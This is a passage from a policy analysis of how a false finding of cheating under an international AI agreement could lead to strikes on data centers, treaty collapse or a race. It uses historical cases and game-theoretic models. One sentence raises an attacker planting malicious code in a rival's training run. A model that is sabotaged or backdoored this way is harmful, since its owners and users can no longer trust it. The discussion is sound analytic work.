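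Others think the strike achieved more. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, holds that Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and, in 2007, Syria postponed both countries' programs for much longer than technical delays might have. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter summarizes, notes that Iraq had no bomb by 1991. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of producing plutonium, and that it never overcame the difficulties. Reiter replies that the reactor would not have produced enough plutonium for a bomb without being discovered, and that Iraq had other design problems to solve before it could build any bomb. In *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), Richard Betts goes further, saying that the attack may have accelerated Iraq's program and that there is no evidence it caused any delay.

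The disagreement is mostly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked, which nobody can observe. Much of the evidence about Iraq's intentions comes from its former scientists, who contradict one another, and one of them, Khidhir Hamza, has been accused of exaggerating his experiences. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, so the bombing may not explain all the growth in its nuclear program. There is stronger evidence that the attack encouraged secrecy. Even INSS, which regards the attacks as successes, says that Israel's enemies learned from them and made later programs harder to attack.

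Osirak is therefore good evidence for the fear that a mistaken strike would drive AI development into hiding, but weaker evidence for the fear that it would speed development up. The chance of acceleration may depend on how advanced the targeted state already is. Braut-Hegghammer proposes in a policy brief on the same research, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011), that a state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner and has officials and scientists with more invested in continuing. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there was little evidence to test it against, since there had arguably been only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure when she wrote.

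If her hypothesis carries over to AI, the United States and China both belong at the advanced end. Iraq needed a foreign supplier for its reactor, and France declined to rebuild it. Both AI powers can build their own data centers and train their own researchers, although China still relies heavily on imported chips. But Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons before Israel attacked, whereas a state that was honestly keeping an AI agreement might have no such ambition to revive. It would still have the motive Saddam described to Jafar, which was to deter the next attack.

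### How the accused state could retaliate

Iraq in 1981 had few ways to retaliate against Israel, but China and the United States could hurt each other badly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney writes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack on it as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that as armed forces come to depend on AI, the data centers that serve them become plausible military targets. A victim might lose computing that its military relied on and conclude that the strike was the start of a wider war.

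**Cyberattacks** are probably the easiest response. Delaney regards them as already normal between rivals, whereas physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice. The victim of the strike can also retaliate this way in secret. But cyberattacks tend to lose their effect, because each successful one reveals a weakness that the other side can repair. To keep up the pressure, the victim might have to try something more visible.

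**Economic retaliation** could include sanctions and export controls. The United States can restrict advanced chips, and China has a strong position in rare earths and other critical materials. These measures would hurt many people with no connection to AI, but they work slowly, which leaves more time to discover the mistake, and governments can lift them. Delaney also mentions proxy wars as a form of indirect pressure, which are much harder to stop.

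**Conventional military retaliation** might begin with the accuser's own data centers. According to TechRadar, bombing Chinese data centers would effectively be a declaration of war, and the victim would be under pressure to treat it as one. But the victim might not be able to respond in kind. According to the simulation's author, it would be almost infeasible for China to strike enough American data centers to cause serious delay, since it would have to hit more targets, much farther away. The victim could instead attack an easier target, such as a military base or an ally of the accuser, which would draw more countries into the dispute.

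Nuclear retaliation for the loss of some data centers seems out of proportion, and a government would have strong reasons to avoid it. The greater danger is a conventional war that neither side can find a way to end. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a state that fired missiles at a rival's data center to uphold deterrence would risk nuclear escalation. The size of that risk depends on a series of further decisions, and a later section considers the odds.

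Whether the fighting stops also depends on what the victim can offer. Delaney estimates a 60% chance or so that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war if it were racing toward superintelligence and China attacked its projects. He imagines a bargain in which both countries slow their AI development. This is one analyst's judgement, but the reasoning is sensible, because a state that is racing can stop. A state attacked by mistake, however, has no secret project to give up. It can invite inspectors, but an accuser that still trusts its original evidence may not be satisfied when they find nothing. The victim would then have to surrender computing power it was entitled to use, or keep fighting.

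### The attacks on Gulf data centers

The physical damage from a strike already has a precedent. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale. The attack followed American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran and was part of a war, unrelated to enforcing an AI agreement.

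AWS groups its data centers into separate zones with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of action at once, which the system could not handle. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, reported disruption, as did payment companies and several large banks. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, some of the damage came from the water used to put out fires. Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability* notes that the fences and guards around data centers are meant to stop intruders and offer no defense against missiles.

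Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment. The attack's effect on the American military is unclear. TechRadar says it knocked some warfighting capabilities offline. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though other contractor data may have been affected. Even after the attack, outsiders could not easily tell what the machines had been doing, but the harm to banks and their customers was much easier to see.

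These events are strong evidence that data centers are physically vulnerable and that civilians depend on them. They are weaker evidence of how a nuclear-armed country would respond to a mistaken strike, because Iran was already at war and was responding to airstrikes that the two host countries had not carried out. The sites also provided general cloud services, so the outages are little guide to how quickly a country could replace a large cluster for training AI. They do resemble the case in which an accuser mistakes an ordinary cloud service for a secret AI project, since the service's customers were the first people affected.

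### Which harms can be undone

Customers who keep copies of their data in another region can restart their services there, as AWS urged its Gulf customers to do, but replacing buildings and chips takes longer. In September, more than six months after the attack, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates were still offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported the same month that some customers in the two countries had lost data permanently. An accuser that admitted its mistake could pay for new buildings, but it could not restore the only copy of a company's records or bring back anyone killed in the strike.

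Cyber sabotage may be hard to reverse even if it leaves the machines intact. A developer can repeat an interrupted training run if it has the data and the time. But Delaney points out that an attacker could plant malicious code in a rival's training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the rival might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive work. If the accuser later realized its finding was false, it could promise that it had planted nothing, but the victim would have to take its word or rebuild the system from scratch.

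Returning to openness may be just as hard. Once a country has moved its AI projects into secret and protected sites, inspectors no longer know how many chips it has or where they are, and an apology would not restore that knowledge. The accuser would have to persuade the victim to declare its secret sites after bombing the ones it had declared before. If retaliation had escalated to nuclear war, correcting the finding would no longer help anyone.

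## How could a wrong finding turn an agreement into a race?

A government that wrongly believes its rival has cheated can respond without using force, by no longer complying with the agreement and starting the training runs it had held back. The accused state then sees a real violation by its accuser and has little reason to keep holding back alone. Both states end up racing, although neither wanted to before the false finding.

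### Legal ways out

Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a *material breach* of a treaty between two states entitles the other state to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The reference agreement exists to make states declare their large training runs, so hiding one would almost certainly count. A clerical error in a declaration probably would not, though the accuser might refuse to believe it was one.

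A single accuser has less power in a treaty with many parties, because the others can terminate it only by unanimous agreement. But any party may suspend its own obligations if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and an AI agreement would probably qualify too, since a state that holds back while a rival races is vulnerable. Adding more parties would therefore not reliably limit the damage from a false finding.

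Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a real breach, so a false finding gives the accuser no right to leave. But establishing that the finding was false could take years. The accuser must notify the other party and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If the accused objects, the two have twelve months to settle the dispute. Either can then ask for a conciliation commission, which has another year to report and whose proposals are not binding. Even this procedure might be unavailable between the United States and China, because the United States never ratified the convention and China joined in 1997 with a reservation to the article that provides for conciliation.

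Most arms control treaties also contain a withdrawal clause, so a party can leave without proving a breach. The usual wording lets a party withdraw, after a period of notice, if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Drafters cannot easily omit the clause, because few governments would sign a security treaty they could never leave.

Terminating a treaty frees the parties from it permanently, while suspending it frees them only temporarily and bars them in the meantime from doing anything that would obstruct a return to it. Under an AI agreement, destroying usage records or removing monitoring equipment might well break that rule. An accuser with doubtful evidence would therefore do less lasting damage by suspending the agreement than by ending it, if the other side was willing to return.

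### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest recent case of an arms control treaty ended by a finding that one side had broken it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it, later saying that the missile could not fly that far, and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

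NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own almost at once. The treaty ended on 2 August. Later that month, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

Western governments broadly accept that Russia broke the treaty, so the finding was probably correct. But no neutral body ever ruled on the missile's range. Although the United States had to persuade its allies for political reasons, the withdrawal clause let it leave on its own judgment. The treaty could therefore have ended the same way if American analysts had been wrong.

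The INF Treaty case also suggests that a finding can be partly an excuse to leave. American officials complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles that the United States had given up, which gave them a reason to withdraw regardless of what Russia had done. A government that had grown tired of an AI agreement might likewise find a doubtful alarm convenient. However, the INF Treaty survived for five years after the first public accusation, which left far more time for diplomacy than a dispute over AI might allow.

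### Why states might respond to alarms they doubt

Even a government that suspects an alarm is false may have a reason to respond to it. The reason comes from the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if both hold back. Two sides that face this choice only once will race, but if they expect to face it many times, each may hold back now to keep the other's cooperation later. They can do this by following a *trigger strategy*, which means holding back until there is an alarm and then racing, for a time or for good.

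If the evidence were perfect, the threat to race would deter cheating and nobody would have to carry it out. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines what changes when the evidence is unreliable, using the example of cartels, whose members agree to produce less so that prices stay high. A member cannot see how much the others produce, only the market price, which may be low because somebody overproduced or because demand was weak. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

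No firm in this model ever cheats. Each can infer that the others had no reason to cheat, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand. They still carry out the price war, because if they did not respond to a low price, every firm could profit from overproducing and blaming weak demand.

Parties to an AI agreement could face the same problem. If they always excuse unexplained gaps in the records, a state that wants to hide a training run can leave a gap. To deter real cheats, they may therefore have to respond to some alarms that they think are probably false. How much harm this does depends on the response they choose.

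### A worked example

Suppose two governments choose in every round whether to hold back or race. One government's payoffs are as follows, and its rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff in the next round is worth 95% of the same payoff now. If both sides hold back forever, each receives 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.95), or 60. If both race forever, each receives 1 a round, which is worth 20. With perfect evidence, the agreement is therefore worth 40 more to each side than constant racing.

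Now suppose that monitoring is imperfect. The chance of a false alarm is 5% a round for the two parties taken together, and if one of them cheats, the chance of an alarm rises to 90%. Both have agreed to race forever after any alarm. Call the value of holding back under this rule *V*. A government gets 3 in the current round. In the next, it has a 95% chance of still being in the agreement, worth *V*, and a 5% chance of being in a permanent race, worth 20:

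*V* = 3 + 0.95 × (0.95*V* + 0.05 × 20)

This gives a value of about 40.5, so false alarms destroy almost half of the 40 points the agreement was worth. If a round is a year, two governments that never cheat have a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of losing their agreement to a false alarm within a decade.

They can do much better by racing for only two rounds after an alarm and then returning to the agreement. The value of holding back rises to about 56.6. But a milder response has to remain harsh enough to deter a cheat. Cheating once gains 2 immediately, because racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. It also raises the chance of an alarm by 85 percentage points, and the expected cost of this depends on how long the racing lasts:

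| Racing after an alarm | Value of holding back | Expected cost of cheating once | Enough to outweigh the gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 58.2 | 1.5 | No |
| Two rounds | 56.6 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Five rounds | 52.9 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Ten rounds | 49.0 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Forever | 40.5 | 16.6 | Yes |

One round of racing after a finding of cheating looks best if governments stay honest, but it is too short to deter them from cheating. Two rounds are enough. A longer race makes each false alarm more harmful and adds only a margin of safety to the deterrent. Governments might reasonably want some margin because they cannot measure what they would gain or lose, but it is hard to see why they would need to race forever.

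More false alarms make the parties race more often. They also weaken the threat of racing as a deterrent, because the more likely a state is to set off an alarm anyway, the less it risks by cheating. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20% while detection stays at 90%, two rounds of racing no longer deter. The parties then need three, and the value of holding back falls to about 45.9. A lower threshold for raising an alarm would normally catch more cheats as well, but in this example detection would have to rise to about 95% before two rounds were even barely enough again.

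These error rates matter more than how conclusive each piece of evidence looks. American officials negotiating with the Soviet Union wanted verification systems that gave unambiguous evidence. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system can be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. An AI secretariat that often reported "unclear" might still be doing its job well.

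### Stricter agreements need harsher responses

How long the racing has to last also depends on how much the agreement demands. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two countries, both with a discount factor of 0.95, that promise to cut tariffs and punish cheating by raising them again. Sustaining a 5% cut required two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts made cheating too tempting.

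The reference agreement is fairly shallow, since states may train what they like if they declare it. A ban on large training runs would be much deeper, and states would gain more by secretly breaking it. If racing alone is worth 6 instead of 5 in the worked example, the parties need three rounds of racing, rather than two, to deter cheating. False findings would therefore tend to do the most damage under the agreements that restrain AI most, because the parties have to respond more harshly to every alarm.

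Some scholars of international law doubt that punishment is needed. They point out that states keep most of their treaties even though enforcement is rare, and they blame most lapses on ambiguous rules, limited resources or events outside a government's control. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of the best known of these scholars, want states to treat an apparent lapse as a problem to solve together. They warn that retaliation can set off a long series of retaliations, which often does more harm than the original violation.

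Downs and colleagues reply that most treaties are easy to keep because states choose ones they expect to keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after its rehearsals have been cut, perhaps because it has started playing easier pieces. If they are right, we can learn little from the record of ordinary treaties about an AI agreement that required rivals to give up something they badly wanted. But the Chayeses' advice would still suit the reference agreement, where a missing declaration may well be an honest mistake and the temptation to cheat is smaller.

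### Why states might not return on schedule

The calculation makes forgiveness look easy because it assumes that both governments know when the race started and when it will end. Green and Porter rely on a similar assumption. The firms in their model all see the same market price, so they begin and end each price war together. A secretariat could provide such a shared signal by announcing its alarms to both sides, but a secret intelligence report could not.

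Suppose American intelligence wrongly reports a hidden Chinese training run. Washington does not reveal the report, but races in rounds 1 and 2 as a penalty and plans to return to restraint in round 3. Beijing sees the American racing in round 1, does not know it is a penalty, and applies its own two-round penalty in rounds 2 and 3. When Washington stops racing in round 3, it finds Beijing racing, which seems to confirm the original report, and starts another penalty. Both governments follow a forgiving rule that ends each penalty after two rounds, but there is never a round in which both show restraint.

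Biased perceptions could have the same effect. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated rivals that try to influence each other through actions instead of negotiation. They note that a larger perceptual bias than the one they assumed would make this kind of bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive. In an AI race, each government would tend to see its own training runs as defensive and its rival's as aggressive. Each could then wait indefinitely for the other to make a convincing first move. Talking would help, because a government could explain why it was racing and say when it meant to stop.

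Experiments also give some reason to doubt that people forgive as the theory recommends. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's model in the laboratory and found that permanent price wars described the participants' behavior better than temporary ones. Governments, unlike the participants, have diplomats and can write a date for returning to cooperation into a treaty. But they also have domestic opponents who would accuse them of trusting a proven cheat, even if no violation had been proved.

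A treaty could reduce these problems by fixing the length of the response in advance and matching it to the evidence. Green and Porter mention that firms might make a price war longer when the price falls further below the trigger. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly respond to a small gap in the records by briefly suspending one obligation, and save longer suspensions for stronger evidence. Cheats would then have some reason to keep their violations small, so even the weakest response would have to do them some harm.

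### When a short race cannot be undone

After a price war, a cartel can raise its prices again and be more or less where it started. An AI agreement might not recover so easily. A state can stop training models after two rounds, but it will still have the models it trained, and its researchers will still know the algorithms they discovered. It could promise to delete the models, but the other side would struggle to check that no copies remained.

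The race might also end before the truce begins. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models AGI as a discontinuous advance that happens only once. Two countries choose in every round between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. In each round there is a fixed chance that one of them develops AGI, which ends the game.

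If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the threat that one country will respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently can keep both going slowly, provided that they gain more from ordinary progress when both go slowly than when both accelerate. As AGI becomes more likely in each round, the prize for getting there first matters more than the threat of future punishment, because there may be no future rounds. Restraint is therefore most fragile when AGI seems close, and a false finding would be especially dangerous then because each side would already be worried about what the other might do with its last chance to get there first.

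The model may understate the danger of a short race, because its chance of AGI is the same whichever pace the countries choose. The paper acknowledges that the real chance might change as research accumulates. If racing brings AGI sooner, even two rounds of racing could decide the outcome.

Suppose that in the worked example each round of racing has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, perhaps because one side makes a breakthrough that the other feels it must match. A race meant to last two rounds then has a 36% chance of never ending, and the value of holding back under the two-round rule falls from 56.6 to about 48.5. That is still clearly better than the 40.5 from racing forever after an alarm, so forgiveness remains worth trying. But if nearly every race became permanent, the forgiving rule would be hardly better than the unforgiving one. Both values also assume that a permanent race would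 be disappointing but not catastrophic. If it could end in catastrophe, false alarms would do more harm under either rule.

No one knows how often a race would become permanent. Large training runs take months to prepare and complete, so a brief lapse might produce only a slightly better model. If progress is gradual, the parties could return to restraint at a higher level of capability. The argument that a race would be irreversible is strongest if AI systems are already doing much of the research, because a state could then gain a great deal from a short period without limits.

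### Would a pause make the next race faster?

An agreement could restrict training without restricting chips. Companies might keep buying chips to serve customers or run permitted experiments, then use them for training as soon as the agreement collapsed. A *compute overhang* is the gap between the compute developers could use for training and the compute they have been using. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that developing AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower, partly because less of an overhang would have built up.

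Suppose an agreement caps the largest training run at 1 unit of compute. Without the cap, the largest run would have tripled every year, and the stock of chips keeps tripling anyway. If a false finding ends the agreement after three years, both countries can immediately go from runs of 1 unit to runs of 27, at a time when each fears the other. Without an agreement, they would have trained models at 3 and 9 units first, and would have had time to study them and find some of their faults.

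The overhang could also weaken the agreement while it is still in force. As the stock of chips grows, a cheat can complete a forbidden run in less time, which gives inspectors less time to notice it. The reward for racing alone rises too, so the parties need harsher responses to deter it. Parties that could forgive false alarms in the agreement's first year might therefore be unable to by its fifth.

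But without the cap, developers would also have reached 27 units after three years. The overhang lets them catch up to roughly where they would have been, so the world has still had three years without the larger models. Whether that delay was worth the sudden jump depends on how people used it. If they learned how to control more powerful systems, the jump might be safer than the gradual progress it replaced. If they only waited for the agreement to fail, they would face the same models with less experience of the intermediate ones than gradual progress would have given them.

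The example probably exaggerates the jump as well. Companies forbidden to train larger models might buy fewer chips, although customer demand could keep their stock growing. Engineers also learn to manage enormous training runs partly by doing them, so a company that had not attempted one for three years would probably have some expensive failures. It might then have to wait for algorithms that researchers can test only at a large scale. Developers have never stopped large training runs worldwide for years and then resumed, so nobody knows how much these delays would matter.

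The size of the overhang depends partly on how the agreement is drafted. The reference agreement allows declared runs of any size, so it should create very little overhang. A complete ban could create a lot, unless it also limited the production or ownership of chips. Drafters could instead set a cap and raise it a little each year to keep the overhang from growing very large, though this would give up some of the restraint they wanted.

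A race after an agreement collapsed would be harmful even without an overhang. Daley thinks rivals are more likely to value warning if an emergency counter-mobilization would hurt them more than hiding their progress would help them. A false finding would cause this kind of emergency over a project that did not exist.

### Why racers cut safety

Abraham and colleagues assume that developers cannot go faster without becoming less careful, which makes racing more harmful. In the one-round version of their model, the country that develops AGI first gets a payoff *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either country accelerates. This loss represents dangers such as losing control of AGI or a war between great powers. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x* of developing AGI first, which is less than half.

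Accelerating against a slower rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is greater, both can hold back safely as long as each expects the other to. In either case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it would incur *c* anyway and can improve its chance of coming first. Even rivals who take the dangers seriously could therefore still race.

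A false finding does its damage by changing what a country expects its rival to do. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 2. The gain from accelerating alone is 1.6, which is less than the cost, so two countries that trust each other hold back and receive 6 each. If both accelerate, they receive 4 each. If only one accelerates, it receives 5.6 and its rival receives 2.4. A country therefore does better by accelerating if it thinks the chance that its rival is accelerating is above 20%. A government could think a breach finding was probably wrong and still start racing because of it, and its rival would then have good evidence that the government was racing.

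The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the shared harm were larger, a country would need to be more suspicious before it accelerated. A government that looked further ahead would have another reason to wait, because its own acceleration would alarm its rival. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike, so it doesn't include false findings, and this illustration has to add one.

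In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) look more closely at how much safety competitors would give up. Each team in their model has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, from none (0) to complete safety (1). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus precautions builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is the share of precautions the winner skipped, so a winner that took 70% of them would have a 30% chance of causing one.

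Teams also differ in *enmity*, which measures how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team weighs the better chance of winning with fewer precautions against the greater chance of disaster if it wins. When one team reduces its precautions a little, the others have a reason to reduce theirs, and this continues until no team can gain by reducing them further.

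In one version of the model, two teams' skill can vary by as much as their precautions can, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. At an enmity of 1, they take only half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. These figures are not forecasts, but they show why the way an agreement ends could matter as much as the fact that it ends. Two governments that let an agreement expire might race fairly cautiously. If one had falsely accused the other of cheating, each would probably mind the other winning much more.

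Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when the teams know each other's skill. If both know the other's exact skill, the chance of disaster in the same example is about 42% at an enmity of 0.5 and 67% at an enmity of 1, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. This is a problem for an agreement based on monitoring, since by the time it collapses, each side will have learned a lot about the other's chips and training runs. That information would soon be outdated, though, and the two sides could hardly have kept an agreement without it.

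Adding teams also makes disaster more likely, both when nobody knows any team's skill and when everybody knows every team's skill. If each government responded to the collapse of the agreement by merging its laboratories into one national project, having fewer teams might offset some of the effect of greater enmity. The model leaves out much else that would matter. For example, it treats precautions only as a delay, though a developer might need some of them to make a powerful system work.

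In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree about whether speed is the problem. Brundage argues that fierce rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will become more serious as the technology improves. Kreps worries more about a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do and might miscalculate. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could make relations more stable by giving everyone clearer expectations.

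If Kreps is right, a race that follows a false finding might be less dangerous than it looks. But her argument depends on transparency as well as speed, and a falsely accused state would have little reason to stay transparent.

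## What followed false findings in the past?

Nobody has yet falsely accused a state of breaking an AI agreement, so the nearest evidence comes from accusations about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Few of these cases are clear examples of a false accusation, because some of the accused states had broken a lesser rule, and in other cases nobody settled the facts.

### Iraq, 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometers. Inspectors left in 1998, so American intelligence agencies had to judge mostly from outside whether Iraq was complying. In a joint estimate in October 2002, they concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and was again producing chemical weapons, of which it might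 have up to 500 metric tons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), by a panel that President George W. Bush set up to investigate the failure, states that all these assessments were wrong.

The nuclear judgment relied heavily on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Nearly everything they believed about the mobile biological plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

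Analysts found this evidence convincing partly because they had missed an earlier Iraqi breach. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had hidden a large program and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. According to the WMD Commission, this discovery strongly influenced their assessments through the early 1990s and afterwards.

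The Commission thinks it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. But analysts began to presume that it did, and to require evidence to the contrary. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story.

Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets should not have made a breach seem more or less likely, because a guilty Iraq would probably have said the same thing as an innocent one. But the tubes were exactly the size used in Iraq's declared rockets. This should have made a breach seem less likely, because someone buying rocket parts was much more likely to order that size than someone building centrifuges.

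The agencies also made their evidence look stronger than it was. The President's daily briefing repeatedly carried reports on the same topics, which seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. Serious doubts about Curveball arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN in February 2003, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but its mandate did not cover how politicians used those judgments.

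Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, which made it possible to check the estimate before acting on it. On 7 March 2003, after three months of renewed inspections, their chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that verification would take months, though not years, even with active Iraqi cooperation (*Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). PBS (2003) reported that Mohamed ElBaradei of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said at the same meeting that the evidence indicated the tubes were for rockets. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, some speakers discounted Iraq's recent steps to disarm because they thought Iraq had taken them only under threat of attack.

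The inspectors did not get the months they needed. Secretary-General Kofi Annan withdrew them after Britain and the United States advised the UN about the safety of its staff, as UN News reported in *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections*. When the invasion began on 20 March, the inspectors had already reached the right answer about the tubes.

After the invasion, the US government sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. Its last head, Charles Duelfer, recounts in *Finding the Truth* that it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The group's key findings, which begin with a chapter called *Regime Strategic Intent*, were that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year, and that it had abandoned its biological program by 1996. The British Iraq Inquiry notes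 that the group still left open a small possibility that some weapons remained. Investigators with an occupying army behind them could not completely prove that the weapons were gone, so a government will struggle to prove this just by letting inspectors in.

But Iraq had not fully complied. The Survey Group found that it had missile projects beyond the permitted range and undeclared laboratories run by its intelligence service. It also found that, until the war, Iraq knowingly gave the UN false information about its old biological program. Saddam hoped to revive his weapons after sanctions ended and, according to PBS (2004), Duelfer concluded that Saddam wanted the world to believe he had more weapons than he did. The finding was therefore false on the most serious charge, though a charge of concealment would have been correct. The same confusion could arise under an AI agreement if a government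 hid the records of an old training run and its rival inferred that a new one was under way.

The United States and Britain cited the threat of weapons of mass destruction as their main reason for invading Iraq, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that more than 1,000 American troops had died by October 2004. The total eventually reached about 4,500. The Iraq Body Count project has documented more than 180,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion, many of them in the later civil war and the fight against Islamic State.

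Nobody can say how many of these deaths resulted from the false finding. American policy had favored removing Saddam since 1998, and some officials might have pressed for war on other grounds. But without the finding, the two governments would have had much more trouble persuading their legislatures and the public.

The false finding about Iraq's weapons made a later accusation harder to act on. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army. Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged to Parliament that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and the House of Commons then voted against taking part in a military response. UN inspectors later confirmed the use of sarin.

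### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum, the capital of Sudan. The main evidence against the factory was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near it in December 1997. The sample contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials also believed that Osama bin Laden had financial ties to a Sudanese military company, and that the company was involved with the factory.

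Some of what officials said about the factory soon proved wrong. They had said it was guarded and produced no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's largest medicine producers, and foreigners had visited it freely. They did not know that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it a few months before the strike. The soil came from outside the building, so even an accurate test could not establish that anyone had made the chemical inside. According to later press accounts, State Department analysts had doubted the evidence before the strike, and the CIA itself had suggested collecting more soil.

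Nobody officially corrected the finding. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the United States opposed one. A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers tested samples from the site and found no EMPTA. The US government froze Idris's bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 when he sued, without admitting it had been wrong about the factory. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that President Clinton and his senior advisers still defended the choice of target, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The finding looks weak, but nobody has shown it to be false.

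The missiles killed a night watchman and injured several other people. The loss of medicines may have done much more harm. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, later guessed that several tens of thousands of people had died as a result. No one has done a study that could confirm this figure, and it depends on how quickly Sudan could import replacements.

Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a VX program would not have broken that treaty. The strike is still relevant because American leaders acted on a finding about a building's purpose that they could have checked further. The United States had just suffered two terrorist attacks, and its leaders feared another. The target was in a poor country that could not attack the United States in return.

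### Soviet suspicion of the American biological program

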